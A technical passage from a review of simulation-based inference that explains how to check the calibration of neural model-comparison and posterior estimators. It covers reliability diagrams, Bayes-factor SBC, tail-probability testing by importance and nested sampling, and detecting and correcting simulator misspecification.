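Nobody knows the exact Bayes factors for real simulators, so the check again uses simulated cases whose source is known. The tester bins fresh cases by the probability the scorer gave to one theory, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. A reliability diagram plots the fraction of cases in each bin that came from that theory against the average stated probability. A calibrated scorer's curve follows the diagonal, and an overconfident scorer's curve is too flat. If a bin holds n_b cases and the true probability is p, the standard error of the fraction is √(p(1 − p)/n_b). Jeffrey and Wandelt use this standard error to judge how much scatter to accept.

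The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b/n) × | average stated probability in bin b − fraction true in bin b |

Elsemüller and colleagues point out that a scorer can get a perfect ECE by giving two theories 0.5 each every time, just as an estimator that returns the prior has perfect coverage. They therefore also report accuracy, which is how often the theory with the highest probability is the true one.

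A small example shows what each number can detect. Two theories that are equally likely before the reading predict x = 1 with probabilities 0.8 and 0.3, respectively. By Bayes' rule, the first theory's posterior probability is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73 after x = 1 and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.7) = 0.22 after x = 0. The table compares the exact answer with two other scorers.

| Scorer | Probability of the first theory after x = 1 | After x = 0 | Average | Accuracy | ECE, narrow bins | Log loss |
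|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 75% | 0 | 0.56 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 0 | 0.69 |
| Overconfident | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 75% | 0.19 | 0.85 |

The log loss is a proper score, so it penalizes both the overconfidence that accuracy misses and the ignorance that the ECE misses. But its minimum is again unknown for a real simulator, so a loss of 0.69 could come from a poor scorer or from uninformative data. The log loss can still rank scorers on the same test cases, and the reliability diagram then shows whether the best one is calibrated.

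Narrow bins bias the ECE upwards, because it adds up absolute differences and chance alone makes every difference larger than zero. A perfectly calibrated scorer that spreads its probabilities evenly over 15 bins will have an average ECE of about 0.017 with 5,000 test cases and about 0.05 with 500. Wide bins bias the ECE downwards, because errors of opposite sign within a bin cancel. With one bin covering the whole range, the overconfident scorer in the table gets an ECE of zero.

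A tester can correct for the ECE's upward bias by estimating the ECE that a perfectly calibrated scorer would get. The tester replaces each true label with one drawn from the scorer's stated probabilities, recomputes the ECE, and repeats these steps many times. If the ECE on the true labels is well above the resulting range, that is evidence of miscalibration.

### SBC for theories and Bayes factors

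Schad and colleagues adapted SBC to Bayes factors in 2022. In the form that Elsemüller and colleagues use, the check subtracts the average posterior probability of a theory from its prior probability:

p(M_j) − (1/n) Σ q(M_j | xᵢ)

The difference should be zero apart from chance. This check detects a scorer that gives one theory too much probability overall, but little else. All three scorers in the table pass. The check is equivalent to a reliability diagram with a single bin. It tests whether posteriors average to the prior, a condition that Modrák and colleagues distinguish from the one behind SBC itself.

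A rank test with ties broken at random is more sensitive. For two theories, the test codes the first as 1 and the second as 0, draws many labels from the scorer's stated probabilities, and ranks the true label among them. If the scorer gives the first theory probability q, the true label ranks in the top fraction q of the scale when the first theory is true and in the bottom 1 − q otherwise. The ranks are uniform only if, for every q the scorer uses, the first theory is true in a fraction q of the cases given that probability. The rank test therefore detects the same errors as a reliability diagram and needs no bins. For the overconfident scorer, 19% of ranks fall in the lowest tenth and 18% in the highest. The scorer that always gives 0.5 passes this test too.

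Bayes factors also allow a check that needs simulations from only one theory. If the data come from M₂, the average of K must be exactly 1:

∫ p(x | M₂) × p(x | M₁)/p(x | M₂) dx = ∫ p(x | M₁) dx = 1

In the two-theory example, K is 2.67 after x = 1 and 0.29 after x = 0, so its average is 0.3 × 2.67 + 0.7 × 0.29 = 1. The overconfident scorer implies values of 9 and 0.01, which average 2.7. How well the check works depends on which theory supplies the data. In the Gaussian variant, it works well with data from the wide theory because the Bayes factor for the narrow theory never exceeds 1.41. It is almost useless with data from the narrow theory because the Bayes factor for the wide theory has infinite variance, so rare extreme values dominate the average.

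### What the checks have found

Elsemüller and colleagues trained a classifier to compare two hierarchical models of normally distributed data from 50 groups with 50 observations each. One model fixes the overall mean at zero and the other lets it vary. On 5,000 new data sets, the classifier had a median expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.014 over 25 repetitions and an accuracy of 89%. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of roughly this size, so the result shows no sign of miscalibration.

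Elsemüller and colleagues also compared the classifier with bridge sampling, the standard method for hierarchical models whose likelihood is known. On 100 data sets, both had a log loss of 0.32, with a standard error of 0.06. Bridge sampling took 152 minutes for these data sets, so measuring its ECE on 5,000 would take about five days. The two methods sometimes gave different probabilities for single data sets, mainly when the evidence was nearly balanced. In one case bridge sampling gave 67% and the classifier 79%. The differences were systematic only when the evidence was extreme. The classifier's Bayes factors levelled off above about 13,000, while bridge sampling gave values over a million for 27 of the data sets. Elsemüller and colleagues attribute this to the log loss, because improving such extreme probabilities barely lowers it.

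A harder test used two theories of recognition memory that make very similar predictions, with only 25 simulated participants answering 50 yes-or-no questions each. The ECE was 0.009, and the log loss was 0.16, again the same as for bridge sampling. A network trained to handle 1 to 100 groups with 1 to 100 observations each was less well calibrated, but only when the groups had about five observations or fewer.

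Jeffrey and Wandelt applied their method to Dark Energy Survey measurements of how gravity distorts the shapes of millions of galaxies. They compared two theories, one in which neighbouring galaxies also tend to align for other reasons and one in which they don't. They trained 13 networks on 20,000 simulations per theory, and the reliability diagram departed from the diagonal by no more than chance would explain. The real data favoured no alignment by about 6 to 1. The networks' disagreement gives an error of ±0.3 in log₁₀ K, so the odds could easily be 3 to 1 or 13 to 1. Networks can be calibrated over thousands of simulations and still leave this much uncertainty about one data set. Jeffrey and Wandelt present the result as a demonstration because they simplified the treatment of systematic errors.

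In psychology, *Validation and Comparison of Non-Stationary Cognitive Models* (2024) identifies the match between network outputs and true probabilities as a key concern. It uses simulated data to test a classifier for four models of decision-making before using it. *Extending Evidence Accumulation Models to Bounded Continuous Self-report Data* (2026) compares two models for each participant. To make the results more reliable, it averages several networks and adds contaminated responses to the training data.

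### Summaries that work within a theory can fail between theories

Many analyses reduce the data to summary statistics before comparing theories. Robert and colleagues warned in 2011 that this can mislead even when the statistics retain all the information about each theory's parameters.

Suppose we have five counts, such as the number of particles detected in each of five minutes. Under one theory they follow a Poisson distribution, and under the other a geometric distribution, which has a much longer tail. For either theory, the total of the counts contains all the information about the unknown mean. Now compare two data sets with a total of 10:

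| Counts | Probability given the total, Poisson | Probability given the total, geometric | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.0116 | 0.0010 | 11.6 to 1 for Poisson |
| 10, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.0000001 | 0.0010 | About 9,800 to 1 for geometric |

A scorer that uses only the total must give the same answer for two datasets with the same total. If a total of 10 is equally likely under the two theories, that answer is 50%, even though the full data strongly support one theory in each case. Collecting more counts doesn't help, because the Bayes factor based on the total settles at the ratio of the two prior densities for the mean, while the Bayes factor based on all the counts keeps growing in favour of the true theory.

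Calibration checks don't detect this loss. The scorer returns the correct probability given the total, so it passes a reliability diagram check, just as an estimator that uses only part of the data passes SBC. Comparing the scorer with a classifier trained on the raw counts can reveal the loss, as comparing two networks can for parameters. Jeffrey and Wandelt prefer uncompressed data to avoid this loss, and Radev and colleagues train a network to learn the summaries. A summary network needs to be trained to distinguish the theories, because one trained only to estimate parameters could learn to keep the total and discard the rest.

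### When the true theory is not on the list

Posterior model probabilities always add up to one, even if every theory on the list is wrong. For example, if the true probability of x = 1 is 0.56, the two earlier theories, which predict 0.8 and 0.3, are both wrong. After 100 independent readings, the exact calculation still gives the second theory a probability above 99% in about 38% of repetitions, and gives the first theory a probability above 99% in about 31%. Changing one reading from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds in favor of the first theory by about 9, so small random fluctuations in the count determine which wrong theory appears nearly certain.

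A reliability diagram can't show how the probabilities behave when the true theory is missing from the list, because its test cases come only from the listed theories. A stated 99% means the theory would be true in 99% of similar cases if the list always included the true one. Without that condition, the number doesn't correspond to any frequency of being right.

Elsemüller and colleagues produced a similar case by giving their memory classifier random answers, which neither theory would generate. The classifier gave one theory an average probability above 0.9999. Bridge sampling gave a matching result, so the network had approximated the posterior well. The probability was high because only two theories were compared.

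Radev and colleagues try to distinguish cases where all theories fit equally well from cases where none fits. Their network outputs an evidence value αⱼ of at least 1 for each of J theories. It assigns theory j a probability of αⱼ/Σα, and J/Σα measures the uncertainty. Evidence values of (5, 5, 5) and (1, 1, 1) both give each of three theories a probability of 1/3, but the uncertainty is 0.2 for the first set and 1 for the second. A penalty during training lowers the evidence values for wrong theories.

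They tested this on six models of decision-making by adding up to ten seconds to every response time. Networks trained with the penalty reached total uncertainty at shifts of more than about four seconds, while uncertainty stayed at zero in a network trained without it. But with the penalty, the loss is no longer proper, and the penalized networks were underconfident on ordinary data. The method also can't detect a missing theory whose data resemble those of a listed one.

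### Letting a language model write the list

A longer list of candidate theories is less likely to omit the true one. In *Program Synthesis for Simulation-Based Inference*, a large language model reads a description of the problem and writes eight candidate simulators, each with its own parameter priors. Evidence Networks compare every pair. The language model then writes variations on the most successful candidates, and the networks repeat the comparison. Finally, NPE estimates the parameters of the leading candidates, which gives joint probabilities for theories and parameters.

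Combining the pairwise comparisons can cause overconfidence even when each one is exact. With eight theories, the obvious method of averaging each theory's seven log Bayes factors against the others multiplies the differences in log evidence by 8/7. In one example, this raised the leading theory's probability from the correct 0.52 to 0.58. Fitting a single set of log evidences to all 28 comparisons by least squares removes the error. The fit also reveals inconsistencies between the networks, such as Bayes factors that favor A over B, B over C and C over A.

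| Simulated truth | Runs in which the leading candidate belonged to the right family |
|---|---|
| Epidemic with lasting immunity (SIR) | 8 of 10 |
| The same with a delay before people become infectious (SEIR) | 5 of 10 |
| Epidemic without immunity (SIS) | 9 of 10 |
| Dark matter clumps in lensing images, six types | 14 of 18 |

The SEIR failures occurred even though the first list of candidates always included that family. Ten noisy counts often couldn't distinguish a short delay from none, and the simpler family then won. Something similar happened with the lensing images. When the simulated galaxies contained an average of 35 small clumps of dark matter, four images led to a first-round probability of 96% for no clumps. With 20 images, this fell to 4%. The 96% could be a correct posterior, because many clumps were too small to affect the images and the theory without them makes narrower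 predictions. But it depends on the priors the language model chose, and different priors might give a very different number.

These counts measure accuracy, so they can't show whether the probabilities are overconfident. The study ran SBC only on the parameter estimates for one simulator and did not test the probabilities of the theories. It describes those probabilities as conditional on the final list of candidates. ModelSMC, a related method from 2026, also has a language model propose the simulators, but it estimates each marginal likelihood with TabPFN, and its tests include real recordings from pharmacology and neuroscience.

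A reliability diagram for the whole procedure would require repeating the search for every test case, because the list of candidates depends on the data. At 2 to 30 minutes per search for the simpler problems, 1,000 cases would take 33 hours to three weeks on one graphics processor. The tester would also have to decide how to draw the true theories, and the method's only prior over theories is whatever the language model tends to write.

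## How small a probability can a limited number of simulations check?

Scientists reject a theory or a parameter value when its probability is very small, so errors in the tails of the estimated distribution can lead them to reject a true one. Calibration checks have the least data in those tails. In 1,000 simulated cases, an exact posterior's 99.9% region misses the true value about once, and one miss is too few to distinguish a long-run rate of 0.1% from one of 0.3%.

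### The error of a measured coverage rate

Each test case is either a hit or a miss. If a miss has probability p, the number of misses in N independent tests follows a binomial distribution with variance Np(1 − p). Dividing the count by N gives the measured miss rate, whose standard error is

√( p(1 − p)/N )

The measured coverage has the same standard error, since it is one minus the miss rate.

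When p is small, its relative error matters more than its absolute error. The relative error is the standard error divided by p, which is about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of misses. Estimating p to within 10% therefore takes about 100 misses, or 100/p tests. Fowlie, Hoof and Handley (2021) use the same formula in *Nested sampling for frequentist computation* and put the minimum for a meaningful estimate at 1/p simulations.

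If the miss rate is p, the probability of no misses in N tests is (1 − p)ᴺ, or about e^(−Np). This falls below 5% once Np exceeds ln 20, which is about 3. Seeing no misses therefore rules out miss rates above about 3/N with 95% confidence.

| Simulations for testing | Example | Standard error at the 95% level | Highest miss rate compatible with zero misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Maps of the early universe | 1.3 points | 1% |
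| 1,000 | Gamma rays from the Crab Nebula | 0.7 points | 0.3% |
| 5,000 | Benchmark by Hermans and colleagues | 0.3 points | 0.06% |

In *TILING I*, Triantafyllou, Mesinger and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion network to reconstruct the universe's initial density, and kept 15% of their 2,000 simulations for testing. In *Learning the cosmic-ray background of Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes with normalizing flows*, Eckner, Calore and colleagues (2026) tested an NPE network on 1,000 simulated observations. They express coverage in Gaussian standard deviations, so 95.4% is 2σ, and state that their test can't resolve coverage beyond about 3.3σ.

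Eckner and colleagues decided in advance to accept differences of up to 2σ between stated and measured coverage. This limit would allow a "3σ" region to have 68% coverage instead of 99.7%, although such an estimator would probably fail their separate rank tests. The largest difference they found was 0.64σ.

The same 1,000 simulations revealed a much subtler error in the posterior's centre. The source's true brightness averaged 0.16 posterior standard deviations below the median, with a standard error of 0.03. For a Gaussian posterior, this shift lowers 95% coverage by only 0.3 percentage points, but it more than doubles the probability that the true value lies over five standard deviations below the median. Eckner and colleagues found no significant shift among simulations with energy spectra similar to the Crab's.

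### The five-sigma standard

Particle physicists usually claim a discovery only at five sigma, meaning that without a new particle, a result at least as extreme would occur about 3 times in 10 million. This is the probability that a Gaussian variable lies more than five standard deviations above its mean. By the 3/N rule, ruling out a higher error rate takes about 10 million tests without a miss. A perfectly calibrated method would be expected to miss about three times in that many tests, and measuring its error rate to within 10% would take about 350 million tests.

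Ten million runs of the stellar-stream simulator would take about 12 years on one processor core, so they are feasible on a cluster. Ten million runs of a simulator that needs 800 CPU hours per run, as in one of the cosmology examples, would take about 900,000 CPU years.

In *An importance sampling method for Feldman-Cousins confidence intervals*, Berns (2023) notes that physicists often stop at two or three sigma when they must find cut-offs by simulation. The ATLAS Collaboration used its 15,000 repetitions per distribution for 68.27% and 95.45% intervals. About 680 repetitions lie beyond the 95.45% cut-off, but fewer than 0.01 would be expected beyond five sigma. *Finite Asimov Sample Construction in Unbinned Neural Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) shows how to calculate an experiment's expected results from a few hundred points, but this doesn't reduce the number of simulations needed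 to validate the learned likelihood.

### The number of posterior draws

The number of posterior draws, M, also limits a rank-based check, because the estimated tail probability changes in steps of 1/M. *OneFlowSBI* (2026) ranks the true value among 399 draws, which gives 400 possible ranks with a probability of 0.25% each. A true value just above the highest draw gets the same rank as one 20 standard deviations away. Eckner and colleagues took 2,048 draws per case, enough for steps of 0.05%, so the number of tests, 1,000, limited their check more than the number of draws did. A check at five sigma would need several million draws per test.

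Running a normalizing flow backwards, as one variant of L-C2ST does, avoids this limit because it needs no posterior draws. If the flow maps the true value of a single parameter to 6, the estimator has placed that value six standard deviations from the center of the flow's standard normal base distribution.

### What histograms and scores register

Suppose an estimator returns a Gaussian posterior, but the true posterior is a mixture of that Gaussian, with weight 99%, and another three times as wide, with weight 1%. The table shows how many true values would lie outside the estimator's regions in 5,000 tests.

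| Region | Expected misses if the estimator were right | Expected misses in fact |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 250 | 273 |
| 99.9% | 5 | 19 |
| Five standard deviations on either side | 0.003 | 4.8 |

The five-sigma miss rate is about 1,700 times too high, but an SBC histogram barely changes. Its lowest and highest tenths each contain 10.2% of the ranks instead of 10%, and this excess reaches three standard errors only after about 65,000 tests. Averaged over all levels, the gap between stated and actual coverage is only 0.3 percentage points. Both measures are insensitive because the error affects few cases and they weight every case equally, however far out the true value lies.

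A tester who counts misses in the far tail would notice this error within 5,000 tests, because about five true values would fall where there should be none. A few thousand tests can therefore be enough to find a gross tail error, but confirming that a tail is accurate takes millions.

The log score does depend on how far the true value is from the posterior's centre. For a Gaussian posterior, a true value z standard deviations from the centre adds z²/2 to the score, so one eight standard deviations out adds 32 nats. In the mixture example, the estimator's average score is 0.013 nats worse than the exact posterior's, a difference that reaches two standard errors with about 4,500 tests. But this comparison requires a better estimator, and its result depends on a handful of cases.

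If the wide component's weight is only 1 in 100,000, the five-sigma miss rate is still 2.7 times too high, but the average log score worsens by only about five millionths of a nat. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, cite a 2019 proof by Brehmer and Strokorb that for every proper scoring rule, some distribution with the wrong tail scores almost as well as the true one. Allen and colleagues show that using several scoring rules together doesn't solve this problem.

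Real posteriors can also pass coverage tests while the accuracy of their tails remains uncertain. In the cosmology study by Alokda and colleagues, the networks differed most from the Gaussian likelihood in kurtosis, a measure of tail weight.

### Simulating rare cases on purpose

Importance sampling, which gravitational-wave astronomers use to correct posteriors, can also greatly reduce the number of test simulations. The tester simulates from a distribution in which the rare event is common, then reweights the simulations. For example, to find how often a standard Gaussian variable exceeds 5, one can draw y from N(5, 1) and give each draw above 5 a weight of exp(12.5 − 5y). About 570 draws are enough to estimate the probability to within 10%, compared with 350 million from N(0, 1).

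*Practical Statistics for the LHC* (2015), which describes how the ATLAS experiment used this technique in its Higgs analysis, warns that the new distribution must be chosen carefully. Berns explains that simulating from a single alternative parameter value can give a few cases very large weights. Pooling simulations from all S parameter values that the analysis tests anyway prevents this, because no weight can exceed S as long as those values include the one in question. Berns's bound implies that, if the values are closely spaced and cover a wide enough range, pooling reduces the variance at five sigma by a factor of more than 100,000 for the same number of simulations at each value.

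Computing these weights requires the likelihood. In SBI, the likelihood would have to be learned, and errors in its tails would distort the test meant to detect them.

Importance sampling needs no likelihood if the tester changes only the distribution of true parameter values and leaves the simulator alone. The likelihood cancels, so each weight is the prior density divided by the new density. In the running Gaussian example, the true value lies five posterior standard deviations above the centre most often when θ is about 3.5 and the measurement error is about −3.5. Drawing θ from N(3.5, 1) reduces the number of tests needed for 10% accuracy from 350 million to about 10 million. The saving isn't larger because measurement errors near −3.5 are still as rare as before. The tester also has to know which parameter values produce the misses.

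*A Bayesian Search for the Higgs Particle* (2015) applies importance sampling to the posterior probability of the theory that there is no Higgs boson. Plain simulation would have needed at least about ten million data sets. The study instead simulated data with a Higgs and reweighted them to represent a world without one. It found that without a Higgs, the posterior probability of "no Higgs" would fall below 0.0066 in only 3 of 10 million data sets. The weights came from the model's own posteriors, which the study computed with a fast approximation, so errors in that approximation could affect the 0.0066 threshold.

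The study then analysed one simulated data set, and all 5,000 posterior draws included a Higgs. It put a conservative 90% upper limit of 0.0063 on the probability of "no Higgs", just below the threshold. If the draws were independent, the argument behind the 3/N rule would give a 90% limit of 0.0005.

Fowlie and colleagues use nested sampling, which approaches the rare region in small steps:

1. Simulate n data sets, typically 100 to 1,000, and compute a score for each that is higher when the data are more extreme.
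2. Replace the data set with the lowest score by a new one that scores higher.
3. Repeat until every score exceeds the one of interest. After k replacements, the estimated probability is e^(−k/n).

For a simplified version of the Higgs search, this method reached 6.5 sigma with about 3 million evaluations of the score, while plain simulation would have needed about 100 billion. A typical run took 300 CPU hours, compared with an estimated 9.2 million for plain simulation.

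Step 2 is the hard part because it requires new data sets that are more extreme than the last one discarded. Fowlie and colleagues did this in a Gaussian test problem by searching over the uniform random numbers that generate the data. This would be difficult with a simulator that doesn't expose its random numbers or uses millions of them. They caution that the steps must run in sequence, that efficiency can fall when the data have many dimensions, and that some versions of the algorithm give wrong answers if many data sets have the same score. SBC ranks produce such ties because every true value beyond all M draws gets the same rank.

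### Extrapolating from moderate probabilities

Another approach is to fit a curve to the moderately rare cases and extend it. Extreme-value theory supplies the curve for a broad class of distributions. Above a high threshold t, the excess follows approximately a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(Y > t + y | Y > t) ≈ (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

Here s sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. The tail falls off as a power law if ξ is positive, falls off exponentially if ξ is zero, and ends at a finite value if ξ is negative.

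With 5,000 tests, only 50 cases exceed the 99th percentile, so the estimate of ξ has a standard error of about 0.14. If the best fit is ξ = 0, the fitted curve reaches the five-sigma probability at some value of Y. The true probability of exceeding that value is 27 times higher if ξ is really 0.1, and zero if ξ is −0.1. Extrapolation also assumes that the tail keeps the same form beyond the observed cases. The wide component with a weight of 1 in 100,000 would probably contribute no cases to 5,000 tests, so no fitted curve could reveal it.

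Formulas from large-sample theory have similar limits. In the simplified Higgs search, the results of Fowlie and colleagues agreed with the slope predicted by a standard asymptotic formula. But for a test of whether the Higgs model fits the data, the usual formula put the five-sigma threshold at a score whose simulated probability was 0.8 in 10 million, less than a third of the intended value.

### Testing tail calibration

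Weather forecasters have developed tests specifically for extreme outcomes. Let Fᵢ be the cumulative distribution function of forecast i and yᵢ the outcome. Allen and colleagues check two conditions above a threshold t:

- **Occurrence.** The number of outcomes above t should match the total probability that the forecasts gave to exceeding t, so Σ 1[yᵢ > t] / Σ (1 − Fᵢ(t)) should be close to 1.
- **Severity.** Among outcomes above t, the values (Fᵢ(yᵢ) − Fᵢ(t)) / (1 − Fᵢ(t)) should be uniform between 0 and 1.

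The formal definition of tail calibration takes the threshold t to the upper end of the distribution, but any real test uses a finite threshold. Ordinary calibration provably doesn't imply tail calibration, or the reverse.

One study compared forecasting methods on 81,548 rainfall forecasts for 112 European stations. Two of the methods differed only in the shape of the distribution they fitted. Their average scores were within about 1% of each other, but the method with the slightly better score had tails that were far too light. At thresholds of 10 and 15 mm, that method failed both a binomial test of occurrence and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test of severity, with p-values of practically zero.

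The other method did much better, though not perfectly. At 5, 10 and 15 mm, its p-values were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 for severity and 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 for occurrence. The 0.83 is weaker evidence of calibration than it looks because only about 400 outcomes exceeded 15 mm. The tests also assume independent cases, but neighbouring stations often record the same storm.

In SBI, yᵢ would be the true parameter value and Fᵢ the posterior. A fixed threshold then tests the posteriors at extreme parameter values. If the threshold is each posterior's own 99th percentile, the test examines the last 1% of the SBC histogram in more detail. With 5,000 simulations, that 1% contains only about 50 cases, and the test doesn't add any.

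Training on tail calibration can worsen calibration elsewhere. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, first show that a forecast can have the best log score yet be miscalibrated both overall and in the tail. They mixed a forecast calibrated overall with one calibrated only in the tail. The individual forecasts had log scores of 1.53 and 1.58. The mixture with the best log score, 1.52, failed both calibration checks.

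They then studied wind forecasts for 124 British stations, using a threshold of 12.5 metres per second, which about 2.5% of observations exceed. All three kinds of model, two of them based on neural networks, were miscalibrated in the tail. For the simplest model, adding a penalty for tail miscalibration to the training loss reduced the tail error by 65% but nearly tripled the overall calibration error.

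## What do the checks show when the simulator is wrong?

SBC and coverage tests take their test cases from the same simulator as the training data. As Thiele points out, they therefore can't detect misspecification, a mismatch between the simulator or prior and the process that produced the real data. A network can pass them all and still have poor coverage on real observations.

Suppose that in the Gaussian example the simulator assumes measurement noise with a standard deviation of 1, but the real instrument's noise has a standard deviation of 2. A perfectly trained network returns N(x/2, 1/2), so its 95% region is x/2 ± 1.39. Real data follow x = θ + 2ε, where ε is a standard normal variable, and the truth differs from the region's centre by

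θ − x/2 = θ/2 − ε

If the real θ values follow the prior, this difference has a variance of 1/4 + 1 = 5/4 instead of the network's value of 1/2. A normal variable with that variance falls within 1.39 of zero 78% of the time.

| Stated level | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage on simulated data | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| Coverage on real data | 33% | 70% | 78% | 90% |

Running more simulations would only confirm the middle row. Checks at a particular observation, such as L-C2ST, don't help either, because they compare the network's posterior with the simulator's. Taking more real measurements of the same θ makes the problem worse, because the prior then matters less and coverage of the 95% region falls towards 67%. If the instrument also had a constant offset, coverage would fall towards zero as the posterior narrowed around the wrong value.

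### Model error and extrapolation error

The error in this example comes from the model. The network returned the exact posterior of a wrong model, and MCMC with the same assumed likelihood would have given the same answer. That answer still has a clear meaning. *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation* (2026) notes that with enough data, MCMC settles on the parameter value that brings the model closest to the real process in KL divergence.

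A network can add extrapolation error when the real data are unlike its training data. *BayesFlow 2* (Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues, 2026) explains that the network's output can then drift from the model's exact posterior until it no longer corresponds to any Bayesian update of the model. The NPE loss covers only simulated data sets, as *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) points out, so it does little to control the output elsewhere.

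Both errors appear in a small problem from *Investigating the Impact of Model Misspecification in Neural Simulation-based Inference* (Cannon, Ward and Schmon, 2022). The simulator draws 100 numbers from N(θ, 1) and returns their mean and standard deviation. The "real" data contain extra noise with a standard deviation of 2, so their standard deviation is about 2.24, whereas in simulations it almost always lies between 0.8 and 1.2.

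The exact posterior does not depend on this number, because in the model the spread carries no information about θ. The posterior is narrow and centred on the mean, which the extra noise also moves, so its 95% region contains the truth only 62% of the time, a shortfall caused by model error. A network, however, was not trained on data with a spread of 2.24 and may not have learned to ignore it. NPE and NLE both matched the exact posterior on the simulator's own data, but on the noisy data their posteriors covered entirely separate ranges of θ. Retraining from other random starting points gave similarly poor results, with errors in unpredictable directions, so no fixed correction would have worked.

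### The 2022 benchmark

Cannon and colleagues extended this example into the first benchmark of neural SBI under misspecification. They used three models whose exact posteriors they could sample: the Gaussian one, a time-series model with changing volatility, and SLCP. For each model they simulated 50 data sets and altered each one with increasing severity. They measured how much of the exact posterior lay inside each network's credible regions. A perfect network's 95% region would contain 95% of the exact posterior however strange the data were, so any shortfall is extrapolation error. Coverage of the real parameter could be lower still, because this measure leaves out model error.

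NPE, NLE and NRE all got worse as the mismatch grew, and their coverage varied more from one trained network to the next. In the volatility model, the alteration was a burst of high volatility in 16 of the 100 time steps, and no method gave satisfactory results at every level of severity. Rejection ABC did better on the other two models, staying conservative on the Gaussian problem and becoming only slightly overconfident on SLCP at the highest level.

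Neither remedy tested was reliable. Ensembles often helped, but some were less conservative than their average member. A training method that favours flat regions of the loss improved some estimators and harmed others. Changing network size made little difference.

### Later evidence on unfamiliar data

The same failure appears in a model of reaction times that psychologists use. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024) compared NPE with MCMC on this model. The posteriors were nearly identical for clean data but differed considerably when 10% of the responses were contaminated, for example by slow reactions when participants' minds wandered.

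Kelly, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators*, divide the network's excess loss at the real observation into a part caused by having too few relevant simulations and a part caused by data the simulator can't produce. Giving more weight to simulations that resemble the observation reduces only the first part. This can matter a great deal. In one detailed neuron model they cite, 99.98% of the simulations drawn from the prior had undefined features.

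A training range that is too narrow is easier to repair. *Don't Cut Corners* (2026) tested NPE with a true parameter near a corner of the square that the training values came from. Networks also trained on some values outside the square matched the reference posterior better. This fix assumes that the simulator is right and only its parameter range is too narrow.

### Detecting a mismatch

Schmitt and colleagues test whether real data look unusual to the network:

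1. Train a summary network to compress each data set into a few numbers, with a penalty that makes these numbers follow a standard Gaussian across simulations.
2. Compress the real data sets and measure how far their summaries are from simulated ones, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two samples.
3. Repeat the measurement with simulated data in place of the real data, to find how large the distance gets by chance.

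The test works only if the mismatch changes the summaries, which it may not. In one experiment, each data set consisted of 100 points in a plane, and the task was to infer the two coordinates of their centre. With a two-summary network, the test detected a wrong prior but missed a wrong noise level and contaminated points. Two numbers are enough to locate the centre, so the summaries could leave out the spread. With four summaries, the test detected all three problems, but the posteriors were less accurate on the mismatched data. A network that discards the spread can't extrapolate from it, but the user then gets no warning that the posterior is too narrow.

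Having more real data sets also makes a wrong simulator easier to detect. In the Gaussian example with doubled noise, x follows N(0, 5) instead of the simulator's N(0, 2). A test with a 5% false alarm rate detects this 22% of the time from a single observation and about 90% of the time from 20 observations, each from a different θ. Schmitt and colleagues found that five data sets were enough for reliable detection in a COVID-19 model.

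Even a clear alarm doesn't reveal the cause. Real data would also follow N(0, 5) if the noise were as assumed but the real θ values had a variance of 4. The two explanations require opposite corrections:

| What is wrong | Distribution of x | Correct posterior | Centre at x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise variance is 4 | N(0, 5) | N(x/5, 4/5) | 0.8 |
| Prior variance is 4 | N(0, 5) | N(4x/5, 4/5) | 3.2 |

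Some mismatches between the simulator and the real instrument can't be detected from the data alone. If the instrument reversed the sign of θ, x would still follow N(0, 2), but coverage of the 95% regions would be 62%, as for the wrong-sign estimator.

Posterior predictive checks test whether the real data look typical of new data simulated from the network's posterior. Thiele notes that these checks are sensitive to both a wrong simulator and a badly trained network. They can also understate a mismatch, because the posterior is already conditioned on the observation. In the Gaussian example with x = 4, the observation is 2.8 standard deviations from the centre of the simulator's data but only 1.6 from the centre of the posterior predictions. Schmitt and colleagues add that a wrong posterior can look legitimate, which makes any check based on it unreliable.

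### Estimators that allow for a mismatch

Robust NPE, which Ward and colleagues introduced in 2022, assumes that the observed summaries s_obs equal simulated summaries s plus an error. Each summary has either a small error or, with some probability, a very large one. The method samples plausible "clean" summaries from

p(s | s_obs) ∝ p(s_obs | s) h(s)

where h is a learned density of simulated summaries, and averages the network's posteriors over them. In the problem with 100 numbers, it could replace the strange spread of 2.24 with a value near 1 and leave the mean almost unchanged. This removes the extrapolation, but the posterior would remain too narrow unless the error model also allowed for enough extra scatter in the mean. The sampling must also run again for every observation, so the method is no longer amortized. Noisy NPE avoids this by adding errors of the same kind to the training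 simulations.

Domain adaptation trains the summary network on simulated and real data together and penalizes any difference between the two sets of summaries, without specifying the form of the simulator's error. This assumes that the differences are irrelevant to the parameters. In *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?*, Elsemüller, Pratz and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by reconstructing 16 × 16-pixel images of handwritten digits from blurred versions. The table gives the reconstruction error (lower is better). For the two adaptation methods, it shows the best result from three penalty strengths.

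| Mismatch | Ordinary NPE | Noisy NPE | Adaptation with a classifier | Adaptation with MMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More blur than assumed | 0.169 | 0.186 | 0.109 | 0.134 |
| 10% of pixels turned black or white | 0.326 | 0.176 | 0.207 | 0.253 |
| Two rows blacked out | 0.326 | 0.202 | 0.173 | 0.175 |
| Digits from a different collection (wrong prior) | 0.252 | 0.312 | 0.342 | 0.312 |

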